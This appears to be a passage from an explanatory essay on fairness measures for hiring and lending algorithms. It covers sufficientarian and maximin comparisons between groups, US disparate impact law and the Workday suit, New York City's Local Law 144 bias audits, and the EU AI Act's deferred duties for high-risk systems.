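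The right way to compare groups depends on the theory of justice. Egalitarians can compare average benefits. Sufficientarians, who believe everyone should have enough, need a different measure. Suppose people need 5 units of food to survive. In one group, 95% have 5.1 units and 5% have none, so the average is about 4.8. In another, 95% have 4.9 units and 5% have 20, so the average is about 5.7. The second group has enough on average, but nearly everyone in it starves. Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, which is 95% in the first and 5% in the second.

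Under a third theory, maximin, the worst-off person should have as much as possible. In one of the paper's examples, six people earning 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour are divided into two groups of three. It matters whether the groups alternate along the scale or one of them has the three lowest wages. Maximin alone does not capture this difference, because the worst-off person earns 10 euros either way, so a group comparison adds something.

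Equality between groups has its own drawback, since a firm can achieve it by making one group worse off. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a proposal by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell to "level up" instead, by requiring a minimum rate for every group. For instance, a regulator could require a bank to approve at least 80% of the people in each group who would repay. A bank that approved 95% of those people in one group and 85% in the other would comply, but one that cut both rates to 70% would not.

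This account offers a reply to Fish and Stark. Suppose everyone who takes a job should gain something from it. A firm that pays everybody 0.5 then fails the test for individuals, even without a comparison of groups. If group A knows it can earn 1.5 elsewhere and group B does not, all the departures from the ideal affect group B, and comparing the groups shows this. Hertweck and colleagues advise against using group measures alone, which would miss the low wage paid to everyone.

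However, the reply works only if the auditor knows the wages people end up with. Hertweck and colleagues compare what decisions are worth to people, not just whom a firm accepts, so their argument supports comparing groups more than looking only at a classifier. They also restrict themselves to what a decision-making system's data can show, and warn against treating a good score as proof of justice. Those data won't show why a candidate accepted a low offer or how many other lenders rejected the same borrower.

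Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, rejects the whole debate about whether algorithms can be fair. He argues that their statistical properties are only vaguely related to what happens to people, so we should examine algorithms within the organisations and politics around them. Evidence from hiring partly supports him, since a fair ranking of job candidates affected where the chosen women came in people's order of preference more than how many women they chose. But the relationship is sometimes closer. When an employer calls back far fewer Black applicants than equally qualified white ones, those applicants have lost a chance at a job, whatever else happens in the market.

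### What current law and audits measure

American employment law separates two kinds of discrimination. As Patty and Penn explain, disparate treatment means basing a decision on a trait such as sex, while disparate impact means that one group gets worse results. An employer that hires 50% of men and 10% of women has a disparate impact even if it ignores sex. The women's rate is 20% of the men's, far below the 80% in the four-fifths rule. The impact can still be lawful if it comes from a requirement closely enough related to job performance.

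An employer that tries to correct a disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. The city of New Haven held an exam for promotions in its fire department. Nineteen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter passed and expected promotion, but no Black firefighter did. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal, since the city would not have been liable for using the exam.

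Several of the proposals for dealing with interaction could have the same legal problem. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, or giving one group larger rewards than another, might lead to a better equilibrium, but both treat people differently because of their group. Removing a biased requirement for everyone carries less legal risk.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. Applicants can still bring their own suits against employers, because the order did not repeal the Civil Rights Act.

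One such lawsuit is against Workday, which supplies hiring software to many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to firms that used its platform. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, without deciding whether the tools discriminate.

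The age claim depends on whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older applicants compared with younger ones. This is still a comparison of how groups fare under a decision rule, but it can cover many employers at once. A court can therefore consider repeated rejections by similar software without modeling how the employers compete. The comparison would not show the court what successful applicants were paid, or whether age discrimination had discouraged others from applying.

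Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.67.

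Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The law also does not require the auditor to find out who was qualified, so the audit measures demographic parity rather than equal opportunity. The audit covers the tool's output even if managers later choose different people. In some circumstances, the auditor may combine data from several employers, which could hide a problem at one of them.

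Annual audits can pick up some effects of interaction. If applicants respond to a tool by training more, gaming it or no longer applying, the next year's selection rates may change. But the auditor would not know why they had changed, and the figures would not include people who had stopped applying.

The audits also depend on someone checking that employers carry them out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

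The European Union's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of such software must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and, where appropriate, tell users how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not require demographic parity, equal opportunity or any other fairness measure, and it sets no threshold like four-fifths.

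It does address one kind of interaction. If a system keeps learning after it goes into use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs will affect the data it later learns from. A hiring tool could create this kind of feedback loop if it rejected most applicants from one group and then learned only from the people it accepted. But the provision concerns the system's data, and does not require anyone to predict wages or decide whether two groups will end up equally qualified.

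These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
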